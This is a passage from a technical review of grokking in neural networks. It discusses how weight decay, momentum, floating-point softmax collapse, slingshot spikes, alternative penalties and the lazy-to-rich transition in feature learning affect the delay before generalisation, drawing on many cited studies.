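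Finally, the formula needs V₂, which nobody knows until the run is over. The paper estimates it from the first 100 steps after memorisation. Over 60 runs with the same settings, the predicted delays were off by 35% on average, and 57 were too long. The actual delays varied by only about 19% around their mean, so the average of some earlier runs would have been a better guess. The method would be more useful for settings that nobody has tried, but these 60 runs do not test that.

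### Momentum and the part that has to shrink

Many training algorithms use momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. Under a steady push, the steps build up to 1/(1 − β) times the size they would have without momentum, or ten times for β = 0.9. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) shows that weight decay gets this boost only if the program applies it in a certain way.

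- **Coupled decay** adds the penalty to the loss, so its gradient passes through the momentum. The delay is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ).
- **Decoupled decay** shrinks the weights directly and bypasses the momentum. The delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ).

In a linear model with β = 0.95, the slow part of the weights shrank about 21 times as fast with coupled decay as with decoupled decay. Kim has not checked this comparison in a neural network. AdamW uses decoupled decay, but the theory does not cover its rescaling of the gradients, which can matter a lot. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, plain gradient descent, which does no such rescaling, never memorised the table with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, because weight decay shrank its weights almost to zero.

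Kim tested the coupled formula on a real grokking task, addition mod 17. A two-layer network with squaring neurons and starting weights five times the usual size fitted its training pairs after about 400 steps and reached 90% test accuracy after about 10,500. Kim tried 27 combinations of η, λ and β, and in the runs that reached 90%, the time to get there was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). All the runs used the same starting weights and training pairs, so it is unclear how much the result would vary with different ones.

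According to the theory, the delay comes from the part of the weights that affects answers only on unseen examples, like the difference w₁ − w₂ in Musat's model. The training loss quickly controls any part that affects answers on training examples, and a part that affects no answers doesn't matter. If the part that causes the delay has size s and has to shrink to ε, the delay is proportional to log(s/ε). In the linear model, making this part ten times larger in the middle of training delayed generalisation by about 1,100 steps, as predicted, without changing any training answer. Two networks with the same weight norm can therefore have quite different delays.

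This picture works less well for the network that learned addition mod 17. Kim identified the relevant directions at step 2,000 and found that the weights along them then shrank several times more slowly than the test loss fell. The relevant directions had probably changed as the network developed new features, which the linear theory does not allow.

### Why less data means a longer wait

Removing training examples changes neither η nor λ, so in the simple formula the amount of data can affect the delay only through log(V₁/V₂), which is far too weak an effect. At the rate Power and colleagues measured on the permutation table, three successive 1% cuts in the training data would roughly triple the delay. To triple it through the logarithm alone, a norm ratio of 10 would have to rise to 1,000. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports average ratios between 7.5 and 28.5 across seven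 primes.

That comparison also varied the amount of data. Every run used half of the table, so the training set grew from about 1,400 pairs at p = 53 to about 8,100 at p = 127. The delay fell by 72%, from 2,086 steps to 585, but the logarithm of the norm ratio fell by only 40%. The paper emphasises the strong correlation between the two (0.91), but two quantities can be strongly correlated even if one changes much more than the other.

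Liu and colleagues offer a better explanation, though not a formula. In a toy addition task, they mapped the training loss against the weight norm and how disorderly the network's representation of the numbers is. After memorising, the network loses norm until it reaches the boundary where the training loss starts to rise. It then slides along this boundary towards an orderly representation, driven only by the part of weight decay that points along it. With less data the boundary is steeper, and the slide is slower. The boundary led to the general solution with 45 or 55 training examples but not with 25 or 35, so the networks trained on the smaller sets would never have generalised.

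On this account, the delay can grow enormously without an enormous norm ratio, because the drift along the boundary can become arbitrarily slow. The same effect makes the simple formula a minimum in the setting of Boursier and colleagues. But Liu and colleagues had to compute the boundary for each training set and did not derive a law that gives its slope from the number of examples. Kim offers no such law either. In Kim's theory, the number of examples affects how much of the weights has to shrink but not how fast.

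Circuit efficiency suggests a similar slowdown close to the critical dataset size. There, the general circuit needs almost as large a norm as the memorising one, so switching to it hardly reduces the weight penalty and the push towards it is weak. Varma and colleagues did not use this to predict the number of steps.

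## Can grokking happen without weight decay?

Grokking can happen without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in the run that made grokking famous, in which they trained a network on division mod 97 for close to a million steps. Later attempts have had mixed results. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay on modular addition, and *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) reports the same for a network with ordinary starting weights trained on a model of magnetism. Manir and Rupa compared depth, architecture, activation function and weight decay, and found that weight decay mattered most.

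If weight decay isn't needed, then either something else does the same job or shrinking the weights was never the cause.

### Slingshots

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, looked for what takes the place of weight decay in the OpenAI experiments. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 weights on modular division, with no weight decay, using Adam, the algorithm that AdamW is based on. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by

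η × (average gradient) / (√(average squared gradient) + c)

where c is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero.

The network fitted its training set by about step 300, but test accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. In between, the norm of the last layer's weights went through cycles. It grew quickly, then the training loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong, and the norm levelled off until the next cycle. The network's internal features hardly changed while the norm was growing but changed rapidly at the spikes, where test accuracy usually jumped too. Thilak and colleagues call each cycle a slingshot because they think it flings the weights into a new region.

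In their runs without weight decay, grokking almost always came with slingshots. Lowering c produced more slingshots and earlier grokking. At c = 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps. They also found slingshots with AdamW and a related algorithm, RMSProp, but not with plain gradient descent.

This doesn't quite show that the spikes cause generalisation. When the gradients are much smaller than c, Adam's step is roughly η/c times the average gradient, so raising c from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ can make the steps up to 1,000 times smaller. The network may have failed to generalise because its weights had almost stopped changing.

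Thilak and colleagues also found that weight decay gave similar test accuracy much sooner and without a clear slingshot, as did fixing the norms of the last layer's weights and inputs. They suspect that slingshots, weight decay and fixed norms all help by stopping the norm from growing out of control. If they are right, slingshots do the same job as weight decay, but more slowly and less predictably.

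### How rounding stops learning

A network that has fitted its training data can keep lowering the cross-entropy just by scaling up its logits. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) calls this naive loss minimisation and argues that, without weight decay, it continues until the computer's arithmetic fails.

Let m be the lead of the correct logit z_t over all the wrong ones taken together:

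m = z_t − log Σ exp(z_j), summed over the wrong answers j

The loss on that example is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient with respect to the correct logit is 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1. Both approach zero as m grows but never reach it. But the usual 32-bit format keeps only about seven significant digits, so once m passes about 16.6, the computer rounds 1 + e^(−m) to exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and so is the gradient for the correct logit. The gradients for the wrong logits stay nonzero, because the format can represent much smaller differences near 0 than near 1.

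*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives an example with three logits, 9 for the right answer and −9 for each wrong one. The true loss is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, but standard software returns zero.

Prieto and colleagues call this failure softmax collapse. A modest increase in the weights can cause it. Suppose that on addition mod 113 the correct logit is 10 above each of the 112 wrong ones, which makes m about 5.3. Multiplying the logits by 2.14 takes m past 16.6. In a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, making the weights 29% larger multiplies the logits by about that much.

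They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on addition mod 113 without weight decay. After it had fitted the training set, its updates pointed largely along the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer (1 would be exactly parallel). Test accuracy stopped improving when softmax collapse began, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit. With a training fraction of 40%, collapse came before test accuracy had risen at all. With more data, test accuracy started to rise and then stopped.

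To check that the missing gradients were responsible, Prieto and colleagues took a network that was generalising and cut off the gradients for the correct logits at epoch 6,000. It stopped improving in much the same way. This is good evidence that floating-point arithmetic causes some failures to grok without weight decay, and that we can learn little from those failures about whether the network needs small weights.

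### Two remedies

Prieto and colleagues tried two changes to training, both without weight decay. One of them, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

For the logits 9, −9 and −9, StableMax gives the right answer a probability of 98%, where the softmax gives almost exactly 100%, so there is still plenty of gradient to learn from. With StableMax, the network that had stayed at chance on 40% of the addition table grokked, while its weight norm rose substantially. Grokking also occurred on other common test tasks. The output weights became concentrated on a few frequencies, as they do with weight decay, though Prieto and colleagues call this a superficial check. So the wave-based solution doesn't seem to need a cleanup driven by weight decay.

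The other remedy, ⊥Grad (pronounced "ortho-grad"), keeps the softmax but removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weight vector w:

g⊥ = g − ((w · g)/(w · w)) w

When the network could not lower its loss by scaling up its weights, training and test accuracy rose almost together, and sooner than with the best strength of weight decay tested. A transformer learning subtraction mod 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

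Norm-based accounts can explain the ⊥Grad result more easily than the StableMax result. A step at right angles to the weights barely changes their norm. Under plain gradient descent, it increases the squared norm by only η²|g⊥|². ⊥Grad therefore keeps the norm nearly fixed, and Liu, Michaud and Tegmark nearly removed the delay from modular addition by holding the norm fixed. With StableMax, however, the network generalised while its norm was rising.

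Rounding doesn't explain every failure either. Shallow networks grok without regularisation when trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy, but Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings. Softmax collapse cannot be the reason, because under squared error larger logits overshoot their targets, so a network can't keep lowering its loss by scaling them up.

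### Rounding also causes the slingshots

In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) traced slingshots to the same error. They removed the spikes by doing only the loss calculation in 64-bit arithmetic.

In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the logits on an example add up to zero. When rounding removes the correct logit's gradient, the others no longer cancel out, and the average of the last layer's weights drifts. Liu, Cao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this drift and a drift in the layer's inputs reinforce each other and grow exponentially. Eventually the correct logit's lead on some examples falls back below the threshold, and the missing gradients return. By then Adam's average squared gradient has shrunk to almost nothing, so dividing by its square root produces a much larger step. In the last layer, the typical change to a weight jumped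 from about 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴, and the loss returned to the level of random guessing.

On modular division, test accuracy rose at each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Liu, Cao and colleagues think the spikes help by knocking the network out of the state it was stuck in.

Barron and colleagues found that spikes can also do a lot of damage. They rewrote the softmax calculation to keep e^(−m), which removes the error without changing the loss function.

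| Task | Weight decay | Test accuracy, standard softmax | Test accuracy, corrected softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b mod 31 | λ = 1 | 94% | 100% |
| a² + b² mod 97 | None | 61%, falling to 23% after a spike | 85% |

They argue that spikes appear to help only in networks that normalise the inputs to the last layer and have no weight decay. In these networks, each spike enlarges the weights, which makes later steps smaller relative to the weights, as if the learning rate had been accidentally reduced.

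The 85% result is in one way better evidence than the StableMax result, because the network trained with ordinary cross-entropy, no weight decay and no spikes. But it is a less clear example of grokking, because the network had already reached about 61% by step 1,250, so any plateau must have been short.

### Other penalties, and a negative one

Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) tried two other penalties on addition mod 97, with a training fraction of 40%. The ℓ1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, tends to make many weights exactly zero. The nuclear norm favours weight matrices built from a small number of patterns. The network grokked with either penalty. Under ℓ1, it generalised even though the sum of its squared weights rose.

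They also prove, under certain conditions, that the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ) for a broad class of penalties of strength λ, the same timescale as for weight decay. The penalty has to favour a solution that generalises, and ordinary weight decay doesn't always do that. Suppose the true weights are (0, 1) and the only training example requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. Minimising the sum of absolute values gives the true weights. Minimising the sum of squares, which weight decay favours, gives (0.4, 0.8), which fits the example but doesn't generalise.

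Notsawo and colleagues ran a larger version with 100 unknown numbers, only five of them non-zero, and 30 measurements. With ℓ1 regularization, the model fitted the measurements early and recovered the numbers much later. With weight decay alone and large starting weights, the error dropped abruptly late in training, as in grokking, but the model never recovered the right numbers.

ℓ1 regularization does not produce grokking in every network. Prieto and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues consistently failed to get grokking with it in transformers, and suggest that ℓ1 pulls on large and small weights equally, so it may be too weak to stop large weights from growing.

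These results are evidence against the ordinary weight norm being the quantity that matters, but the networks were still trained with some kind of penalty. *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks* (Golechha, 2024) reports grokking outside the expected range of weight norms in deep networks trained on real-world data with cross-entropy. According to Bertolotti and Cazzola, these networks grokked even under negative regularisation, which pushes the weight norm up. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues have also reported grokking with a rising norm.

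These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the network has to shrink its weights to reach a fixed Goldilocks zone. They are weaker evidence against the circuit efficiency explanation, which depends on how large the logits are for a given norm, not on the norm alone.

### A model that groks on its own

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, by Baye Malick Gning and Elvis Dohmatob, contains a model simple enough to solve. The task is to predict a label y, which is +1 or −1. The input has one true feature, equal to εy, and d noise features, which are random numbers unrelated to the label. The true feature is always right, but it is faint because ε is small. The model's prediction is

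f = uv × (εy) + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

where the z's are the noise features. Training adjusts u, v and the w's to reduce the squared error on n examples. Let θ = εuv be the contribution of the true feature. The general solution has θ = 1 and all the noise weights at zero.

The noise features can fit most of the training labels through chance correlations, and they do so quickly. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, they remove about 90% of the squared error and get roughly 99.9% of the training labels right, while being useless on new examples. The true feature's contribution grows much more slowly, because its gradient contains the small factor ε. Once the noise weights have settled,

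dθ/dt ≈ 2ερ θ(1 − β − θ), with ρ = 1 − d/n and β = λ/(ερ)

Here t is the number of steps times the learning rate. θ grows slowly while it is small, then faster, and levels off at 1 − β. The time scale of this growth is 1/(2ερ), so halving ε doubles the delay. With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the time scale is 500.

The table shows what Gning and Dohmatob's formulas give for this case if θ starts at 0.01.

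| Weight decay λ | Time to 95% test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,100 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 3,900 | 99.9% |
| 0.00015 | 4,800 | 97% |
| 0.0002 | Never | About 91% |
| 0.001 | Never | About 50% |

The model groks without weight decay. A little weight decay lengthens the delay, and a lot prevents grokking. With 395 noise features for 400 examples and a very faint true feature, even λ = 0.00001 was enough to prevent it. Gning and Dohmatob's main results include no case where weight decay shortens the delay, whereas on modular addition it does.

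Weight decay probably gets in the way here because the general solution needs larger weights than memorising does. For θ to reach 1 when ε is 0.01, the product uv must be 100, so u² + v² must be at least 200. The noise weights that fit the training labels have a squared norm of only about 9. Memorising is therefore the efficient solution in this model, so circuit efficiency would also predict this effect. Weight decay should help when the general solution needs smaller weights, as it seems to for modular addition with enough training data.

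The model still generalises, because 360 noise features can't fit 400 labels exactly. About 10% of the squared error remains, and only the true feature can remove it, so minimising the training loss keeps moving the model towards that feature. The OpenAI network, by contrast, had ample capacity to memorise the whole training set and could drive its loss almost to zero that way.

When there are more noise features than examples, the noise features can fit every label. Training then barely strengthens the true feature, and test accuracy stays near chance with or without weight decay. So Gning and Dohmatob have proved that a long delay doesn't require weight decay, but only for a model that cannot memorise completely.

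### Losing the solution again

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, study anti-grokking, in which a network that has grokked loses its test accuracy much later in training. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* reports such a drop in accuracy after around ten million steps. Both papers include runs without weight decay to see how the training algorithm alone affects the norm.

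Anti-grokking is compatible with a Goldilocks zone. Without weight decay, training on cross-entropy can keep increasing the weight norm, which could eventually exceed the zone's upper limit. If that is the cause, the collapse should happen at a similar norm in repeated runs, and moderate weight decay should prevent it.

It is more of a problem for circuit efficiency, which doesn't obviously explain why a network would lose the more efficient circuit while the training set stays the same.

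Rounding is another possible cause of anti-grokking wherever the loss is cross-entropy. In Barron and colleagues' run on a² + b², one spike destroyed most of the network's test accuracy. Repeating the long runs with their corrected softmax would show whether anti-grokking has the same cause.

### Is circuit efficiency wrong or just incomplete?

To explain grokking without weight decay, Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may already weakly favor efficient circuits, and that weight decay strengthens this tendency. The theory would then be incomplete rather than false.

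A proof by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li gives this some support. It shows that in networks where scaling the weights only scales the logits, gradient descent keeps increasing the normalised margin, a form of efficiency, after the network has fitted its training data. But with cross-entropy and plain gradient descent, grokking this way would take about 10¹⁰⁰ steps, according to an estimate by Lyu and others that Liu, Cao and colleagues cite. Adam enlarges small gradients, so it could be far quicker, at least until rounding interferes. Prieto and colleagues describe softmax collapse as cutting this process short, which makes their results look more like support for Varma and colleagues' reply than a refutation of it.

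A rising weight norm is not enough to tell whether there is an implicit pressure towards efficiency. In a three-layer network without bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the logits by eight and leaves the normalised margin unchanged. Researchers would need to measure this normalised margin, which is the margin divided by the norm raised to the power of the number of layers, in the StableMax and negative-regularisation runs. If it climbs during the plateau, some implicit pressure towards efficiency is plausible, but if it stays flat or falls while test accuracy rises, efficiency can't be driving those runs.

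Researchers could also test this with ungrokking. They would take a network that has learned the general solution, switch off weight decay, correct the softmax and continue training on a small part of the table. If gradient descent favours efficient circuits by itself, the network should lose the general solution below some dataset size. That would be strong evidence for an implicit pressure towards efficiency, especially if the network kept the solution on larger datasets. If the network kept it even on small datasets, the result would be harder to interpret, because the pressure might exist but act too slowly to see.

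The ℓ1 penalty would allow a sharper prediction. If training favours solutions with a low penalty, efficiency under ℓ1 should be measured in logits per unit of summed absolute weights, and the critical dataset size should change accordingly. Researchers could estimate the new size by comparing memorising and generalising networks, as Varma and colleagues did for the ordinary norm, and then check whether ungrokking begins at that size. They should name the pressure before the run, because an unspecified "implicit pressure" could explain almost any result.

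## Is grokking a late start of feature learning?

Late feature learning explains much of grokking, though probably not all of it. A network can fit its training data with internal features that are still close to random, and generalise only after it has replaced them with better ones. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposed this as the cause of grokking. Their account needs neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm, so it covers several training runs that are hard to explain by circuit efficiency. Gning and Dohmatob treat the same shift as one case of a more general separation of time scales.

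### Lazy and rich training

While the weights w are still close to their starting values w₀, the network's output on an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f(w₀, x) lists how strongly the output on x responds to each weight. These responses act as fixed features of x, and training only changes how much each one contributes to the output. Researchers call training lazy while this approximation holds and rich once the features change substantially.

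The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by their features:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′)

If K is large, a training step that raises the output on x′ also raises it on x. In lazy training K stays fixed, so the network's output on an unseen example depends on which training examples the random starting weights make similar to it.

A model with a single weight shows how a network can fit its data while barely changing its features. Let the output be α(w² − 1), with w starting at 1 and a target of 1. If α = 100, w only has to reach 1.005, and the output's gradient with respect to w changes by 0.5% on the way. If α = 0.1, w has to reach 3.3, and the gradient more than triples. Multiplying the output by a large α therefore makes training lazy, as do larger starting weights, smaller targets and very wide layers.

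### A target with one important direction

Kumar and colleagues' main example has D inputs, drawn from a bell curve, and a target that depends on them only through one direction β:

y = ½(β · x)²

The network has N neurons with weight vectors w_i, and its output is

f(x) = (α/N) Σ [w_i · x + (ε/2)(w_i · x)²]

The output scale α controls how lazy training is. The alignment ε controls how well the starting features suit the task, because the target is a square and a small ε gives squares little influence. Averaged over the neurons, the output becomes

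f(x) = α w̄ · x + (αε/2) xᵀMx

where w̄ is the mean weight vector and M is the average of w_i w_iᵀ, which records the directions the neurons point in. In a wide network they start out pointing equally in all directions. A perfect solution has w̄ = 0 and M = ββᵀ/(αε), so every neuron has to line up with β.

A lazy network cannot turn its neurons. It has to treat the target as an arbitrary quadratic function, which has D(D + 1)/2 coefficients, or 5,050 when D = 100. A network that can learn features mainly has to find β, which is only 100 numbers. With far fewer than D examples, neither kind of network should generalise. With many more than D², the lazy solution is already right on unseen inputs and there is nothing to wait for. Grokking should occur in between, where the network can fit the data lazily but can generalise only by learning features. Kernel theory puts the upper end at roughly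 D²/(2ε²) examples. (The paper's main text has ε there instead of ε², but its own derivation gives ε².)

The experiments matched this. With 50 training examples the network failed to generalise, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together. In the runs that grokked, test loss first rose, because the initial features fit linear patterns best and the target contains none. The neurons began to align with β after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, and test loss then fell. These runs used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the weight norm rose.

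A larger α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. A smaller ε also lengthened the delay, but led to a lower final test loss because the network could not rely on its starting features.

In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues changed only the labels. They ranked patterns by how easily the starting kernel could learn them, then trained the network on one pattern at a time. It generalised immediately on the easiest pattern, grokked on roughly the 70th, and never generalised on the 100th. I see no obvious way to explain this ordering by the weight norm alone.

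### Removing the delay from modular addition

Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on addition mod 23 with squared error, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It grokked while its weight norm rose. They take this as evidence against the circuit efficiency explanation, because the general solution had a larger norm than the memorising one. Squared error makes comparing the norms fairer than usual, since the outputs cannot grow indefinitely.

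It is still not a refutation. In a run of this kind, training loss was about 0.06 when training accuracy reached 100%, and it kept falling, so the memorising solution did not yet fully match the target outputs. The plateau was also short, since training accuracy was perfect by about epoch 2,000 and test accuracy rose at around epoch 3,000 to 4,000. The mod 23 network was trained on 90% of the table.

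Their best-known result is for the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, trained with AdamW and cross-entropy. Lowering α to 0.15 almost eliminated the delay. At α = 0.5, raising the weight decay λ from 1 to 5 also eliminated it, and raising α to 1.4 then brought it back.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the starting norm mattered in earlier experiments only because it controls laziness. But α and the norm are hard to separate. Scaling a network's weights also scales its output, so lowering α is much like starting with smaller weights, which should also shorten the delay under the Goldilocks account of Liu, Michaud and Tegmark.

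The balance between layers may be a better test. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate it with the model f = abx, where two weights of similar size speed up each other's growth, as the input and output waves of a neuron do. If a is much larger than b, nearly all the change happens in b, and training is lazy. An experimenter can change this balance without changing the overall norm. According to Nam and colleagues, Daniel Kunin and colleagues shortened the delay in a modular arithmetic transformer by starting its later layers with larger weights, which shifts learning to the earlier layers. Nam and colleagues see grokking as the result of a poor starting point in the lazy regime.

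A more basic problem is that the transformer groks even though its training diverges from the lazy approximation very early, as Kumar and colleagues find in an appendix. They call the move from lazy to rich training a "sufficient but not necessary" mechanism. The two-layer network that He and colleagues trained on addition mod 23 does not fit a strictly lazy phase either, because each neuron already had a main frequency by the end of memorisation.

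### Why random features are bad at addition

Suppose that 3 + 5 = 8 is missing from the training set of a very wide two-layer network that receives a and b side by side. The starting kernel depends only on how many symbols two examples share in the same position, so the most similar training examples are those that begin with 3 or end with 5. None of them has the answer 8, because changing only one of the two numbers changes the sum, so they all push the prediction towards wrong answers.

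Mohamadi and colleagues use a related symmetry to prove that a lazy network needs to train on a fixed share of the table. Random starting weights treat all symbols alike, so randomly renaming the symbols should not change a lazy network's average performance. Its kernel is also fixed before training, which leaves only one adjustable coefficient per training example for each output, too few to approximate all the renamed tables. Ordinary gradient descent treats the symbols alike too, but the limit no longer applies once the network's features start to depend on the data.

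The difference in how much data lazy and rich training need is especially large in a version of the task where the network classifies triples (a, b, c) as correct or incorrect. To generalize, a lazy network needs a fixed share of all p³ triples, while a network that fits its training data and keeps its largest weight small needs a share that shrinks roughly as 1/p.

In their two-layer networks, the kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted the training set, and then changed drastically. Smaller starting weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy, although in the triples version both improved more slowly. Mohamadi and colleagues report that simple transformers also leave the lazy regime only after fitting the data, which is hard to reconcile with the early departure that Kumar and colleagues saw. The groups used different settings and measures, so both could be right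 about their own networks, but it remains unclear when transformers leave the lazy regime.

### How long the lazy phase lasts

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) derives the length of the lazy phase for networks with very large starting weights and weak weight decay. In its theorems, α is the scale of the starting weights rather than of the output.

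During the lazy phase, weight decay shrinks the weights but barely changes their direction. At time t (steps times the learning rate) their size is about αe^(−λt). In a network with κ layers, this size multiplies the effect of any small change in direction by (αe^(−λt))^κ. While that factor is large, a tiny change in direction is enough to fit the data, and the features stay as they were. The factor stops being large when αe^(−λt) falls to about 1, which happens at

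t ≈ log(α)/λ

or after log(α)/(ηλ) steps. This is also the time weight decay alone would need to shrink the weights by a factor of α.

The theorems also explain why the jump can be sudden. For any small number c, if α is large enough, the network is still lazy at time (1 − c)log(α)/λ but has approached a different kind of solution by (1 + c)log(α)/λ. This later solution meets the necessary conditions for fitting the data with the smallest norm or, in classification, for having the largest normalised margin. Those conditions are not sufficient, so the network may not have found the best solution. The proofs also don't cover ReLU, because it is not smooth.

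Lyu and colleagues tried three tasks in which they could say what the early and late solutions should be.

| Task | Early solution | Late solution |
|---|---|---|
| Labels depend on 3 of 100,000 inputs; 256 examples | Spreads its weight over many inputs and fails | Uses few inputs and reaches 100% test accuracy |
| Ordinary multiplication table with 5% of the cells known | Puts 0 in unknown cells, unless the mirror-image cell is known | Uses the table's simple structure and fills it in |
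| Labels separated by a wide gap along one random direction; 32 examples | Reaches 100% test accuracy | Falls to nearly 50% |

On the multiplication table, the network fitted the known cells in about ten steps, and test loss dropped after about a million steps. The formula gives 230,000 steps for these settings, which is reasonable for a result that is exact only as α goes to infinity.

The last task shows the reverse of grokking, which Lyu and colleagues call misgrokking. The network moved from features that suited the task to features that did not, so leaving the lazy regime does not guarantee better performance on unseen data.

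They also reproduced grokking on addition mod 97 with a two-layer ReLU network. The network fitted the training data within a million steps and generalised within about ten million. Larger starting weights delayed the jump. Without weight decay, the network still generalised eventually, but gradually.

### What drives the features to change?

Tian (2025) argues in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* that weight decay lets a network learn features after it has fitted its training data. In a two-layer network trained with squared error, the output layer first fits the data using random hidden features. A perfect fit would leave no error to learn better features from, but weight decay keeps the fit slightly imperfect. The remaining error, which is proportional to the weight decay coefficient λ when λ is small, provides the gradient that trains the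 hidden neurons.

At this stage each neuron learns almost independently of the others, by climbing an energy function:

E(w) = ½‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²

where X contains the training inputs, Y the answers with their average removed, and σ is the neuron's activation function. The energy is high if the neuron's activity is informative about the answers. For squaring neurons, the whole addition table and an odd p, Tian proves that every local maximum is a single frequency. All these maxima have the same energy, p/16, so the neuron's random starting weights decide which one it climbs. He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their equations for the growth of waves.

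The lazy-to-rich account is often criticised for predicting that features will change without specifying what the new ones will be. Tian's analysis answers this criticism. Kumar and colleagues' alignment measure shows how poorly the starting features suit a task, but it doesn't predict that the new features will be waves. Tian derives the waves from the task. The single-frequency peaks survive if there are enough training examples, but with too few the neurons climb other peaks that do not generalise. As some neurons learn their frequencies, the remaining error pushes others towards the missing frequencies.

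Tian tested the role of weight decay in grokking on addition mod 71, with 2,048 neurons and 2,016 training examples. Over 15 random seeds, the network grokked with weight decay λ = 0.0002 but not with λ = 0. In both cases the output weights changed first and the hidden weights later.

Kumar and colleagues' network may have grokked without weight decay because it was too small for lazy training to fit its data exactly. Tian's network had more neurons than training examples, so its output layer could fit the data exactly with random features, leaving no error. Kumar and colleagues used 100 neurons, which gives about 6,900 weights, and their training set contained about 10,900 target numbers (476 pairs with 23 outputs each). Even a lazy network that used all its weights could not generally fit that many numbers exactly. The remaining error could then drive feature learning without weight decay.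 Training the same network at several widths would test this explanation.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, follow the leftover error further. They assume squared error and a network with κ layers in which scaling the weights only scales the output. Suppose the starting kernel has strength S for some pattern in the answers, meaning that training steps change the output along that pattern at a rate proportional to S. After the lazy phase, the fraction of the pattern that the network has still not fitted is

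κλ/(S + κλ)

where λ is measured relative to the scale of the data loss. With κ = 2 and λ = 0.01, the fraction is 2% for a pattern with S = 1 and 50% for one with S = 0.02. So the largest fractional errors remain where the features are weakest.

That error then strengthens the kernel. For a single wave pattern in a two-layer network, the approximate equation is

dS/dt = 2λ(ay/(S + 2λ) − S)

Here y is the size of the pattern in the answers and a is how strongly the error feeds back into the kernel. Pracher and colleagues assume that a is positive and roughly constant. The factor λ in front sets the rate, so the delay is again of order 1/(ηλ) steps. S grows smoothly, but the model gets an unseen pair right only once the correct logit exceeds the highest wrong one. If many unseen pairs reach that point at similar values of S, test accuracy jumps.

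Strong weight decay lowers the level at which S stops growing. If that level is below what generalisation requires, the network never groks, and if it is only slightly above, S reaches the required value very slowly. This might explain why some runs in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* needed about 44,000 steps at λ = 2, although the theory does not cover AdamW or cross-entropy.

On addition mod 97, wave patterns in the kernel kept sharpening between steps 3,000 and 20,000, though training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time. Pracher and colleagues also trained 7,560 two-layer networks and 1,890 small transformers on addition mod 23, varying the learning rate η and the weight decay strength λ. In both sets, the time to generalise was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). The median transformer that grokked reached 80% test accuracy after 0.92/(ηλ) steps.

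These sweeps are weaker evidence for feature learning than they look. Pracher and colleagues concede that linear models with fixed features have the same timing. Their predicted boundary between memorising and grokking also depends on values of S that they fitted to that boundary. Taken literally, these values mean that S rises by only 0.03% before the network generalises, and an extra correction makes this growth about 25 times slower than in the equation. They treat the values as effective quantities, not measurements of the kernel. This seems right, but it means the fit cannot show that the kernel grows as the theory describes.

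They got closer to a causal test by intervening on the kernel. They trained 40 pairs of networks, with the same starting weights and data within each pair. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra loss that pulled its kernel towards that of a trained teacher network. These networks reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. Better early features therefore seem to shorten the delay before generalization, even after the extra loss is removed. However, the teacher had trained on a different split of the table, so its kernel may have contained some information missing from the students' training examples.

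### Step size relative to weight size

How fast features change depends on the size of each training step relative to the size of the weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) calls this ratio the effective learning rate. For Adam and similar algorithms, it is the learning rate η divided by the weight norm. Doubling the norm therefore has the same effect as halving the learning rate, at least in networks where the overall scale of the weights does not affect the answers.

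Lyle and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the table for addition mod 117. When they regularly reset the weights to their starting norm, it generalised quickly and consistently. When they let the norm vary, it needed strong weight decay to do so. On this reading, weight decay helps because it shrinks the weights, so a step of a given size changes them proportionally more. This may also be why Howe's control runs failed, since their weight norms were two to three times larger than usual.

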